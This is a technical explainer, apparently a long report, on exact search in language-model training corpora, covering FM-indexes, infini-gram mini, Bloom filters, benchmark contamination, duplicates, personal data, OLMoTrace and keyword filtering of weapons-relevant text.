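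A program can recover the text by starting in row 0 and applying the formula repeatedly, noting the symbol in the transform each time. This gives a, n, a, n, a, b, which is "banana" backward. The index therefore doesn't need a separate copy of the corpus, and anyone who publishes an FM-index also publishes the text.

### Backward search

To count a string, the engine processes it from its last symbol to its first. At every step, it keeps the block of rows whose suffixes begin with the part processed so far. If that block starts at row $s$ and ends just before row $e$, then after adding a symbol $c$ in front, the new block is

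$$s' = C[c] + \text{rank}(c,s), \qquad e' = C[c] + \text{rank}(c,e).$$

For "ana", the search begins with all seven rows:

| Symbol added | String so far | Start | End | Rows in the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (empty) | 0 | 7 | 0 to 6 |
| a | a | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 to 3 |
| n | na | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 and 6 |
| a | ana | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 and 3 |

The last block is the one that binary search found in the suffix array, and its size gives the same count of 2.

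The number of steps depends only on the length of the query, so counting "ana" takes three steps whether the text is seven letters or a petabyte long. Each additional byte in the query adds a step, so long queries are slow.

### Saving space at the cost of speed

Backward search calculates ranks repeatedly, and scanning the transform from the start each time would be too slow. The FM-index therefore stores the transform as a wavelet tree, which reduces each rank calculation to counting zeros and ones.

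For `annb$aa`, one possible tree has three levels. The top level has a 0 for every "a" and a 1 for everything else, which gives 0111100. The next level covers the four symbols that are not "a", `nnb$`, and has a 0 for "n" and a 1 for the rest, which gives 0011. The lowest level covers `b$` and has a 0 for "b" and a 1 for the end mark, which gives 01.

To find how many times "n" occurs above row 4, the engine counts the ones among the first four bits of the top level. There are three, so it then counts the zeros among the first three bits of the next level, 001, and gets 2. In practice, the index also stores running totals, so the engine doesn't have to count from the beginning.

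The tree also compresses the text. The most frequent letter, "a", gets the shortest code, a single bit, so the three levels total 13 bits instead of the 14 that two-bit codes would need. The savings are far greater on web text, where Liu estimates that an index reduced to little more than the tree would be 0.26 times the size of the corpus. Some of this compression presumably comes from the long runs of identical letters, because unequal letter frequencies, which Liu gives as the cause, compress English only to somewhat more than half its size.

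Counting matches requires nothing else, but locating them requires the suffix array, and the FM-index keeps only a sample of it. If the index stores positions for every third row of `banana$` (rows 0, 3 and 6), it can look up one of the two matches for "ana" directly, because row 3 stores position 1. The other match is in row 2, which has no stored position. The engine applies the LF-mapping once and reaches row 6, which stores position 2. This step moves back one symbol in the text, so the match is at position 3.

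To display the surrounding text, the engine also needs to find the row of a given position, so the index keeps a sample of the inverse suffix array, which lists the row of each position.

Infini-gram mini stores every 32nd entry of the suffix array and every 64th entry of its inverse, which makes the whole index 0.44 times the size of the text. Storing fewer entries would bring that ratio closer to 0.26 but lengthen the walk to the nearest stored entry, and each step of that walk needs several disk reads.

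### Infini-gram mini in practice

Xu and colleagues convert the documents to UTF-8, join them with a byte value that never occurs in UTF-8, and split the result into shards of up to 700 gigabytes. They also index each document's metadata, such as its web address, so users can search that too.

Infini-gram mini indexed text 18 times faster than SDSL, the best earlier implementation. For an 8.7-gigabyte file, SDSL took 5,847 seconds and 75 gigabytes of memory, while infini-gram mini took 324 seconds and 24 gigabytes. Much of the speedup comes from parallel processing, because SDSL ran each step on a single thread and infini-gram mini spread the steps across a machine with 128 virtual processors. The total computation may therefore have fallen by much less than the indexing time.

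The final version of the paper reports indexes for 83 terabytes of text, which took 99 days to build on one such machine. With 137 machines, one for each shard, building them would have taken 19 hours. The first version covered 46 terabytes, and the four Common Crawl snapshots from April to July 2025 account for the difference.

Indexing time also depends on how repetitive the text is. A 653-gigabyte shard of the Pile took 15.7 hours, while a slightly larger shard of DCLM-baseline took 12.1. Liu attributes the gap to duplicates, which make up more than 60% of the Pile's documents. When two suffixes begin with the same long passage, the program has to read to the end of that passage before it can sort them.

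The smaller index makes searches slower. The table shows how long an average query took on the Pile, by Liu's measurements:

| Query length | infini-gram | infini-gram mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes | 13 ms | 106 ms |
| 20 bytes | 14 ms | 182 ms |
| 100 bytes | 13 ms | 696 ms |

A 1,000-byte query took infini-gram mini 4.8 seconds on the Pile and 8 seconds on the January 2025 crawl. Retrieving text is also slow, because the engine has to rebuild it byte by byte. A 3,000-byte passage took 1.9 seconds on the Pile and 4.5 seconds on DCLM-baseline. These delays hardly matter to someone checking a few dozen phrases, but they add up for someone looking up every sentence of a large exam.

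Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* states that queries are case-sensitive and can begin or end in the middle of a word. A search for "nurse" therefore finds "nurses" but not "Nurse". Two copies of a sentence that look the same on screen may not match, because curly and straight quotation marks are different bytes, and so are a space and a line break.

Liu estimates that Common Crawl's petabyte of text would need 1,500 shards and 1,200 machine-days, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines. Liu extrapolates from the rate achieved on the 83 terabytes, which seems reasonable because the shards are independent. The index would take up about 440 terabytes.

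According to the Allen School (2026), the computer science school at the University of Washington, storing an index of the whole Internet with earlier methods would cost around $500,000 a month. If that figure assumes an index six times the size of the text, an infini-gram mini index would cost about $37,000 a month at the same storage prices. The saving is smaller relative to the original infini-gram, which needs only about four times as much space as infini-gram mini on DCLM-baseline.

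### Suffix automata and Bloom filters

Suffix automata and Bloom filters also support exact search. An automaton takes far more space than an FM-index, and a Bloom filter takes far less.

A suffix automaton is a network of states connected by arrows, each labeled with a symbol. Paths from a fixed starting state spell only strings that occur in the text. Strings that end at the same positions in the text share a state. In "banana", every "n" comes after an "a", so "n" and "an" lead to the same state.

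This lets a program read a long passage once, from beginning to end, and track the longest match at every point. With a suffix array, the program has to start a new search at each position.

The disadvantage of an automaton is its size. Liu reports that Merrill and colleagues built one for 1.3 terabytes of text in 2024, and that it was 29 times the size of the text. That is about 38 terabytes, slightly more than infini-gram mini needs for all 83 terabytes of its text.

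Data Portraits, which Marone and Van Durme presented in 2023, uses a Bloom filter as a membership sketch, a compact record that can show whether a string was in the corpus. It does not store the text or the positions.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0, together with several hash functions, each of which maps any string to a random-looking position in the row. To add a string, the builder sets the bits at its positions to 1. To check a string, the user looks at the bits at its positions. If any of them is 0, the string was definitely never added. If all of them are 1, it was probably added.

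A positive result from a Bloom filter isn't certain because different strings can share bits. Suppose a filter has ten bits and two hash functions. Adding "ban" sets bits 2 and 7, and adding "ana" sets bits 4 and 7. If "nab" hashes to bits 2 and 4, the filter returns a false positive for it, since both bits are set although nobody added "nab".

With $m$ bits, $k$ hash functions and $n$ strings added, the false-positive rate is about

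$$\left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k.$$

A Bloom filter with ten bits per string and seven hash functions has a false positive rate of 0.8%. Cutting the 1.3 terabytes of the Pile into consecutive 50-character pieces would produce about 26 billion strings. A filter for them would take about 33 gigabytes, or 2.5% of the size of the text, compared with 588 gigabytes for the FM-index.

A copied passage rarely starts exactly where one of the filter's pieces starts, so the user has to test the 50 characters that begin at each position. A copied passage of 99 characters always contains one complete piece, but finding it can take 50 tests. With a false-hit rate of 0.8% per test, about a third of the passages that were never in the corpus would produce at least one false hit. Two hits exactly 50 characters apart are much stronger evidence of copying than a single hit.

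A Bloom filter also can't count occurrences, show a document or find a phrase shorter than the pieces of text it was built from. An auditor who gets a hit can't read the surrounding document to check whether the passage is harmful or part of a warning. But a developer could publish a filter for a closed corpus without releasing the text, which is impossible with an FM-index. Outsiders could then test passages they already have, but not discover new ones.

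### What the public services cover

The table lists the main corpora that the two services offered in mid-2026, according to their documentation.

| Corpus | Documents (billions) | infini-gram | infini-gram mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 3.16 | 4.61 trillion tokens | no |
| DCLM-baseline | 2.95 | 4.34 trillion tokens | 16.7 TB |
| Dolma 1.7 | 3.40 | 2.60 trillion tokens | no |
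| RedPajama | 0.93 | 1.39 trillion tokens | no |
| The Pile (training part) | 0.21 | 383 billion tokens | 1.3 TB |
| C4 | 0.36 | 198 billion tokens | no |
| Seven Common Crawl snapshots, January to July 2025 | 18.5 | no | 65 TB |

The entry for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most useful one for studying a particular model. Its index also covers the data used to tune the model as an assistant. Infini-gram offers similar indexes for two related models, OLMo 2 13B and OLMoE. All three indexes use Llama 2's tokenizer, so their tokens are not the ones the models saw in training.

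Both services cover the Pile and DCLM-baseline, so a user can search both for the same phrase and see how many occurrences the token-based search missed because of token boundaries. Infini-gram mini also offers its indexes for download, so a team can search them on its own machines instead of sending queries to someone else's server.

Others have started to build on infini-gram mini. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* uses it to index 1.36 billion news articles from ten years. The index is sharded by date, so a single search gives an exact count for each year.

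Neither infini-gram nor infini-gram mini lists FineWeb or the training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. The newest web text in either service dates from July 2025, so a search there can't show whether a page published since then has entered Common Crawl.

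## What exact search has established

Exact search works best when the investigator already knows the wording or format of the text. An investigator can search for a test's published questions word for word, use a document as the query to find its copies, find phone numbers by their fixed format, and look up a model's answer in the corpus.

### Test questions in training text

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. If those questions appear in a model's training text, which researchers call contamination, the model may reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out, and its score then overstates its ability.

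Xu and colleagues searched for the questions of 24 benchmarks with infini-gram mini, using a sample of 1,000 where a test was longer than that. They cut each question into substrings of 50 characters, one starting at every word, and calculated the share that occurs at least once in the corpus:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of substrings found}}{\text{number of substrings}}.$$

They label a question "clean" if the share is below 20%, "dirty" if it is at least 80%, and "suspicious" in between. A benchmark's contamination rate is the percentage of its questions that are dirty.

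Take an invented question: "A baker makes 48 rolls in the morning and sells 3 bags of 12. How many rolls are left at noon?" It has 94 characters, so a 50-character substring fits only if it starts within the first 45. Ten words do, from "A" to "sells". Suppose that the corpus contains a single copy of the question, on a page whose author may have changed a word:

| Change in the copy | Substrings found | Label |
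|---|---|---|
| none | 10 of 10 | dirty |
| "baker" to "farmer" | 8 of 10 | dirty |
| "48" to "60" | 6 of 10 | suspicious |
| "sells" to "packs" | 0 of 10 | clean |

The last change has such a large effect because "sells" is near the middle of the text, which is so short that every 50-character substring includes the middle. The same change to a question of several hundred characters would break only about nine substrings. The method is therefore strictest with short questions, and it misses rephrased or translated questions of any length.

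The table shows the rates, in percent, for seven of the benchmarks. They come from the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public bulletin that Xu and colleagues maintain. The newest column covers the June 2025 Common Crawl snapshot. Anyone can submit more benchmarks for checking.

| Corpus | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | OpenbookQA (elementary science) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | SQuAD (reading comprehension) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
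|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 13.2 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| DCLM-baseline | 28.4 | 34.1 | 15.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 40.1 | 0.0 |
| Jan. 2025 crawl | 13.5 | 11.9 | 14.6 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Feb. 2025 crawl | 9.0 | 4.0 | 30.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| March 2025 crawl | 12.1 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| April 2025 crawl | 11.5 | 3.8 | 13.4 | 0.7 | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
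| May 2025 crawl | 11.7 | 4.2 | 13.2 | 74.2 | 40.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| June 2025 crawl | 9.2 | 4.8 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 0.0 |

(In Liu's thesis, the rate for GSM8K in DCLM-baseline is 5.0%. That is probably a copying error, since the thesis also describes GSM8K as very clean in that corpus.)

The highest rate is 74.2%, for GSM8K in the May crawl. It was 0.7% a month earlier and 7.3% a month later. MGSM, a benchmark that takes its 250 questions from GSM8K, reached 72.8% in the same crawl. The crawler probably happened to fetch one page, or a few, with most of the test on it, since hundreds of pages are unlikely to have appeared and vanished that fast. The rate can't confirm this, because a question counts as dirty whether the corpus contains one copy or a thousand.

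In the first version of the paper, SQuAD was the worst case, at about 40%. Xu and colleagues had then checked only the Pile, DCLM-baseline and the January and February 2025 crawls, in which GSM8K never exceeded 5.5%. SQuAD's figure is still 40.1% in the final version, and GSM8K overtook it only because the added crawls included the one from May.

The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, either. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues looked up the passage instead of the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a corpus can contain them without containing any of the test's questions. The Pile includes a copy of English Wikipedia, yet only 2.8% of the passages count as dirty there. Perhaps editors had rewritten the articles by the time the Pile's makers copied them, or formatting differences prevent a match.

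The abrupt changes from month to month also make it hard to see a trend. Xu and colleagues conclude that newer benchmarks are gradually becoming contaminated, and AIME 2024 does appear only in the 2025 crawls. But it has just 30 questions, so 40% is 12 questions, and the count fell to 4 in June. For a developer who trains on several crawls together, the highest month matters more than the latest, because a corpus that includes the May crawl contains those copies of GSM8K whatever the June crawl contains, unless filtering removes them.

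### What the hits contain

Because the engine also retrieves documents, Xu and colleagues could check what surrounds each dirty question. They had a language model sort the cases, with these results in percent:

| What the corpus contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Jan. 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| the question with its answer, in the benchmark's format | 72.5 | 82.6 | 58.0 |
| the question with its answer in ordinary prose | 4.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
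| the question without the correct answer | 18.1 | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| unrelated text that happens to match | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The second row includes a research paper in the Pile that rewrites a multiple-choice question about a hawk's prey as a statement with the correct animal filled in. The accidental matches come from very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" is a test item in one benchmark and also occurs in dialogue in DCLM-baseline.

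Some copies exist because the benchmark took its questions from the web, as AIME 2024 did. Others come from online quizzes and later benchmarks that include the questions, or from blogs and papers that quote them as examples.

Elazar and colleagues got similarly uneven results when they searched four older corpora for 82 test sets. In 67 of the sets, fewer than 5% of the questions turned up in any corpus. But RedPajama contained every question of COPA, a test of cause and effect, while C4 contained 0.6%. C4 contained 64% of WiC, though, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. WiC's sentences come from dictionaries, so many of the hits are probably ordinary dictionary entries that give both sentences as examples.

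### From a contaminated corpus to a model

These rates don't measure how much a particular model's score benefited. Xu and colleagues didn't train or test a model. The Pile and DCLM-baseline are finished training corpora, but the 2025 crawls are raw, and developers discard most of a raw crawl before training. They may remove test questions too. A model trained before May 2025 can't have learned GSM8K from the May crawl, though it may have learned it from an earlier one. Even a model that trained on a question may not remember it.

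Xu and colleagues describe a "dire evaluation crisis". Their data show that the questions and answers of popular tests can easily end up in training data by accident. To find out whether this inflates scores, researchers would have to compare a model's results on contaminated and uncontaminated questions of equal difficulty, or give it new questions of the same kind. Contamination rates are useful for choosing which questions to set aside.

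### Copies of whole documents

Elazar and colleagues also looked for duplicates in all ten of their corpora. Comparing every document with every other would take far too long, so they computed a hash of each text, a short code that is always the same for identical texts. They counted documents with the same hash as duplicates. Two different texts can in principle share a hash, so they repeated the count with a different random setting, and none of the more than 7 billion counts changed.

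| Corpus | Duplicate documents | Share of all documents | Distinct texts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 139 million | 66% | 65 million |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 1,255 million | 54% | 342 million |
| RedPajama | 460 million | 49% | 219 million |
| OSCAR (web pages) | 165 million | 38% | 20 million |
| S2ORC (scientific papers) | 3.7 million | 33% | 1.8 million |
| C4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

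The last column helps explain the duplicates. In the Pile, each duplicated text occurs about twice on average, which fits its makers' decision to include some sources more than once. In OSCAR, the average is about eight, and the most common texts are website boilerplate. One of them, a notice that users must register before logging in, occurs 1.8 million times. In LAION-2B-en, the most common caption is "Front Cover", which occurs a million times.

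In OSCAR, 38% of documents have the same full text as another document, but only 1% share a web address with another, so matching addresses would have missed most of the duplicates.

The hash changes completely if a single character differs, so the zero for C4 means only that no two documents are identical. Elazar and colleagues found near-copies there by plotting document lengths and looking for lengths that were far more common than nearby lengths. In C4, this turned up pages generated from templates, such as those of a phone directory site with one page per number. In the Pile, nearly 1% of all documents are exactly 8,194 characters long, because they come from a set of mathematics exercises that someone had cut to that length.

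### Phone numbers and addresses

An investigator can search for personal data by its format, without knowing the individual phone numbers or addresses. Elazar and colleagues searched for phone numbers, e-mail addresses and IP addresses using regular expressions, which are patterns that a program can match against text. Their phone pattern matches three digits, three more and then four, with optional brackets, spaces, dots or hyphens between the groups. The e-mail pattern requires an @ sign and a dot after it. The pattern for IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet, matches four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots.

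Many other numbers fit these patterns, so the researchers discarded phone and IP matches with "ISBN", "DOI" or a # sign within 50 characters. They then read 100 matches of each kind from each corpus, where a sample of 100,000 documents contained that many, and recorded the share that were genuine. They multiplied this share by the number of matches to estimate the true total. In mC4-en, the largest of the corpora, the phone pattern matched 6.2 billion strings, of which an estimated 66%, or about 4.1 billion, were phone numbers.

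| Corpus | E-mail addresses (precision) | Phone numbers (precision) | IP addresses (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4-en (web pages) | 201 million (92%) | 4,068 million (66%) | 98 million (44%) |
| OSCAR | 63 million (100%) | 107 million (91%) | 3.2 million (43%) |
| RedPajama | 35 million (100%) | 70 million (94%) | 1.1 million (30%) |
| The Pile | 20 million (43%) | 38 million (65%) | 4.1 million (48%) |
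| C4 | 7.6 million (99%) | 20 million (92%) | 0.8 million (56%) |
| The Stack (program code) | 4.3 million (53%) | 45 million (9%) | 4.5 million (55%) |

The same search pattern can be reliable in one corpus and nearly useless in another. More than nine in ten matches for phone numbers are correct in C4, but fewer than one in ten are in The Stack, where code is full of long numbers. Typical false matches are property listings, article numbers and, for IP addresses, software versions such as 10.0.0.163. Applying C4's precision to The Stack would give a tenfold overestimate of the phone numbers there.

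Low precision also makes the estimate less certain. If 9 of 100 matches are genuine, the true share could easily be from 4% to 16%, which puts the total for The Stack between about 20 and 80 million. Some samples were much smaller, and the 100% precision that Elazar and colleagues report for phone numbers in S2ORC is based on a single match.

They also say that mC4-en has the most personal data relative to its size, which is true of phone numbers and IP addresses but not of e-mail addresses. Their per-token figures for mC4-en seem to use OSCAR's token count by mistake. With the right counts, OSCAR has about 132 e-mail addresses per million tokens and mC4-en about 74.

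Elazar and colleagues don't estimate recall, which they say is difficult for this task. The phone pattern fits North American numbers and misses most formats used elsewhere, so the true totals are probably higher. But many genuine matches belong to companies and public offices, so they don't identify a person. Names and home addresses have no fixed format, so no short pattern would find them.

### Tracing a model's answer

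With OLMoTrace, the search starts from something a model has written. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe the tool, which works with OLMo models and returns its results while the user waits. It takes five steps:

1. **Find the matching passages.** The tool looks for the longest runs of tokens in the answer that also occur in the training data. A run can't start or end inside a word, continue past a period or line break, or lie within a longer match.
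2. **Keep the rare ones.** It multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest results. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. **Fetch documents.** It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, chosen at random if there are more.
4. **Merge.** Overlapping runs become one highlighted passage, and excerpts from the same document become one entry.
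5. **Rank.** It sorts the documents by BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer together as the query.

The rarity filter favors runs that are long or contain unusual words. If five common words each make up 2% of the corpus, their frequencies multiply to about three in a billion. The frequencies of two rare words, each one in a million, multiply to one in a trillion, so the filter favors the shorter run. An earlier design kept the longest runs, and switching to rarity raised the share of first-ranked documents that were relevant from 57% to 64%.

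The first step requires a search from every token of the answer. Each search takes about 960 disk reads (about 40 steps, with two reads per step, in each of 12 shards). The average answer in the team's test had 458 tokens, so it needed about 440,000 reads, which would take 5.5 seconds at the disks' limit of 80,000 reads a second. The first three steps together took less than that, 4.46 seconds on average, probably because some of the data was already in memory. Because the disks are the bottleneck, the team turned off the prefetching that speeds up single searches in infini-gram.

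The test used 98 conversations from inside the Allen Institute for AI. The runs of text that the tool kept averaged 10.4 tokens. About 97% of the documents it retrieved came from pretraining data and 2.4% came from the data used to tune the model as an assistant, even though the tuning data makes up only about 0.05% of the training documents.

A human expert rated the top five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The average was 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for all five. GPT-4o rated the same results slightly lower, but its ratings largely agreed with the expert's (rank correlation 0.73). The team used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the tool. By those ratings, the final version averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for all five, and 63% of first documents were at least on the right topic. No person rated the final version, and the team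 tuned and scored it on the same conversations, so its scores may be slightly too high.

The ratings measure whether a document is on the topic of the answer, not whether it influenced the answer. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. In one of their examples, an OLMo model names the event that Seattle built the Space Needle for, and the tool finds the same words on a web page. The model may have learned the fact from that page, from another with the same words, or from pages that word it differently, which the tool can't find. Testing this directly would require retraining the model without the page and asking the same question. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, but they require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

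A passage without a highlight isn't necessarily original, either, because the tool hides all but the rarest matches.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo model's answers to moral questions in several languages. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The paper takes the low share in decisions as a sign that the model doesn't copy its judgments, but a decision is presumably only a few words long, so it could never have supplied many of the matches.

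*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) used OLMoTrace to find the source of code whose variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on excerpts of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On excerpts of more than 15 tokens, it fell behind by 30 to 45 percentage points on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name splits the excerpt into shorter matching pieces, which also occur in many other programs.

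### Why these searches work

In all of these searches, the investigators already knew the wording, or at least the format, of what they were looking for. Most of their strings were also long or distinctive enough that an accidental match was unlikely. The errors came largely from the exceptions, such as a five-word question or a ten-digit number in program code. The investigators could also read the text behind each hit, which is how Elazar and colleagues learned that nine in ten "phone numbers" in The Stack were not phone numbers. An auditor looking for dangerous knowledge can still read the hits, but usually has to guess the wording.

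## Keyword search for weapons-relevant content

In a keyword audit for hazardous content, someone writes a list of terms, a search engine finds the documents that contain them, and someone reads those documents to judge whether they are dangerous. The first and last steps need an expert. The search engine returns every page that names a poison gas, whether it contains instructions for making the gas, first-aid advice or a history of the First World War.

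Search terms can be names of weapons agents, their ingredients, microorganisms, laboratory methods or equipment. Names of rare agents produce few hits, while names of ingredients produce many because most ingredients also have ordinary uses. Because experts' time is expensive, auditors have taken their terms from an existing book or had a language model extract them from papers, and they have read few of the hits.

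### The Apertus audit

In a small audit, Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched their index of Apertus training data for 17 terms from a single book on chemical warfare agents that contains synthesis instructions. The list mixes warfare agents, explosives and common industrial chemicals. The table shows how many documents contained at least one term.

| Language | Documents |
|---|---|
| English | 2,960,000 |
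| German | 580,000 |
| Italian | 230,000 |
| Spanish | 220,000 |
| Portuguese | 220,000 |
| French | 120,000 |
| Dutch | 120,000 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40,000 |

The team's indexing speed implies that the English part has about 5.3 billion documents, so the list matched about one in 1,800. The other seven languages account for a third of the total. (The paper calls these figures both documents and hits. If the team added up separate counts for each term, a document with two terms counts twice.)

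The team reports raw counts because earlier research suggests that whether a model memorizes something depends on how many times the model is trained on it, rather than on its share of the corpus.

Common industrial chemicals dominate the counts. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues write that most mentions of them "would occur" outside instructions for making weapons. That is very likely true, but they don't report reading a sample to check. Their search for slurs and insults also matched harmless uses, on a larger scale. It returned over a billion hits in English, and some of the most frequent terms in other languages were ordinary words for dying and killing.

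The team considers a few of the rare terms unequivocally connected to chemical weapons and found substantial numbers of them in non-English text. They conclude that developers have to curate their data in many languages. The conclusion is sensible, but the counts are weak evidence for it, since even a rare agent's name appears in toxicology papers and treaty texts. The team also suspects that excerpts from the book are in language models' training data. An exact search for sentences from the book could have tested this, but the paper reports only counts of single terms.

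### Why most hits are harmless

Even a good list returns mostly harmless documents if hazardous ones are rare. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of a billion are hazardous, and that a list matches 90% of these and only 0.3% of the rest. It finds 900 hazardous documents and misses 100. It also matches 0.3% of the 999,999,000 harmless documents, which is about 3 million. The precision is

$$\frac{900}{900 + 2{,}999{,}997} \approx 0.0003,$$

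or one hazardous document in about 3,300 hits.

Reading all the hits at one minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A random sample of 1,000 hits is manageable, but it has a 74% chance of containing no hazardous documents, so an auditor who read one could easily conclude that the corpus was clean.

For half of the hits to be hazardous, the list would have to match only about one harmless document in a million, which no list of ingredients could do. Adding a second filter is more realistic. If a classifier kept 95% of the hazardous hits and 1% of the harmless ones, about 31,000 documents would remain, 855 of them hazardous. One person could read all 31,000 in three months.

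These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents 542 prompts for testing whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, describes high-risk knowledge as a tiny fraction of tens of millions of biomedical articles. It proposes excluding only a narrow set of topics from training data.

### A term list built from reference papers

A developer who wants to remove hazardous text can delete all the search hits without reading them. This also removes some harmless text, but it requires no expert review. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects a model.

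As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, the study used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on biology that is related to bioweapons but not dangerous in itself. The exam comes with a reference set of 24,453 papers on its subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

The team used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, to extract scientific terms that were unlikely to occur in ordinary text from 15,231 of the papers on the exam's subjects. In a second pass, they used the model to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They then kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in papers on the exam's subjects. The final list has 6,178 terms, including names of viruses, cell lines, proteins and laboratory methods. Some are very broad, such as the name of an entire research field.

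A document had to contain at least two of the terms to be flagged. The list still flagged 8.42% of the 410 million web documents in the main stage of training, or about 35 million. In the final stage, which used a smaller collection with much more scientific text, it flagged 9.36%. When a classifier reviewed these flagged documents, the share removed fell to 4.96%.

The classifier was deliberately strict, rejecting a document if any part of it had a predicted probability above about 1% of being on the target subjects. With the threshold at 50%, the two steps together removed only 0.94% of documents in the main stage and 2.02% in the final stage.

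Keyword lists can also be written by hand, as in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used one to remove stories and essays about hostile AI. The researchers aimed to catch all 230 relevant documents in a labeled set while removing less than 10% of the training data. Because they tuned the list on that set, catching all 230 wouldn't show how many relevant documents it misses elsewhere.

### How often the list was wrong

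O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on labeled documents. It flagged 98% of the documents on the target subjects. Of all the documents it flagged, 58% were on those subjects, or 44% when the test also included web pages.

The test behind the 98% figure favors the keyword list. The test papers come from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms, so they share a vocabulary. About two thirds of the target documents in the larger test are rewrites of those papers by a language model, and the instructions for at least one kind of rewrite required keeping all technical terminology. The web pages in the test come from a set that the list had already flagged, so it could hardly miss any of them. The test therefore doesn't show how many relevant web pages the list misses, especially pages in plain language.

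The precision figures don't apply to the real corpus either. More than a third of the test documents were weapons-relevant, a far higher share than in a web corpus. The harmless test documents were also unusually hard to classify, since many were biology papers. Judging from the published figures, the list flagged about 69% of the harmless documents.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the list's errors on the training corpus, because labeling enough documents would have been too much work, but their other numbers allow a rough estimate. They had Llama classify about 75,000 web pages that the list had flagged, and it labeled 11% of them relevant. In the main stage, the classifier with the 50% threshold also kept 11% of the flagged documents. These two figures aren't independent, since the team trained the classifier partly on Llama's labels. If they are about right, the list removed around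 4 million relevant documents and 31 million others.

The team also read a few of the removed documents. Many were ordinary medical papers. Others had little to do with biology:

- a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic
- an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied

All three had passed the classifier's review as well as the term list, so the second step was far from precise too.

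### What filtering did to the models

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. The table shows their scores in percent, and guessing gives 25% on each test. The first column leaves out exam questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For the second column, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. MMLU measures general knowledge.

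| Training data | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Term list alone in both stages | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Term list alone, then list and classifier in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. Their general scores barely fell, although the keyword list had removed tens of millions of harmless documents. In a blog post about its *Deep Ignorance* study, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI says this result made it more worried about filtering too little than too much. Benchmarks like these would probably miss some of the damage, though, such as lost knowledge of the pandemic's economic effects.

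Removing whole documents is imprecise, since a long document may contain only one relevant paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared it with removing individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous content. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to knowledge of biology. In their largest models, removing tokens made learning medicine about 7,000 times less compute-efficient, compared with about 30 times for removing documents. They used trained classifiers to choose the tokens. A keyword search also gives the exact position of each hit, but a dangerous passage may extend far beyond the matched term.

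It is less clear how long the effects of filtering last. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on 305 million tokens of papers on the exam's subjects, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one. But in *DETER* (2026), another study that uses medicine as a stand-in, a filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The two studies measure different things, and a model may well learn to predict a field's text long before it can pass an exam in it. Still, *DETER* suggests that missing a small number of documents may be enough for filtering to fail.

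### Adding a term list to a classifier

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also tested a term list, but as an addition to a classifier. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe what they count as six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- a small language model trained on labeled examples
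- a large language model following written instructions, in two versions
- a comparison of how well an ordinary model and one specialized in harmful text predict a document
- a simple classifier based on words and word pairs
- a list of names, which scores a document by how densely they occur in it

The list took the least compute of the methods. It scores a document by its density of names, so it treats long documents differently from the two-term rule of O'Brien and colleagues. A dangerous page in the middle of a textbook triggers the two-term rule but hardly raises the density of names in the whole book.

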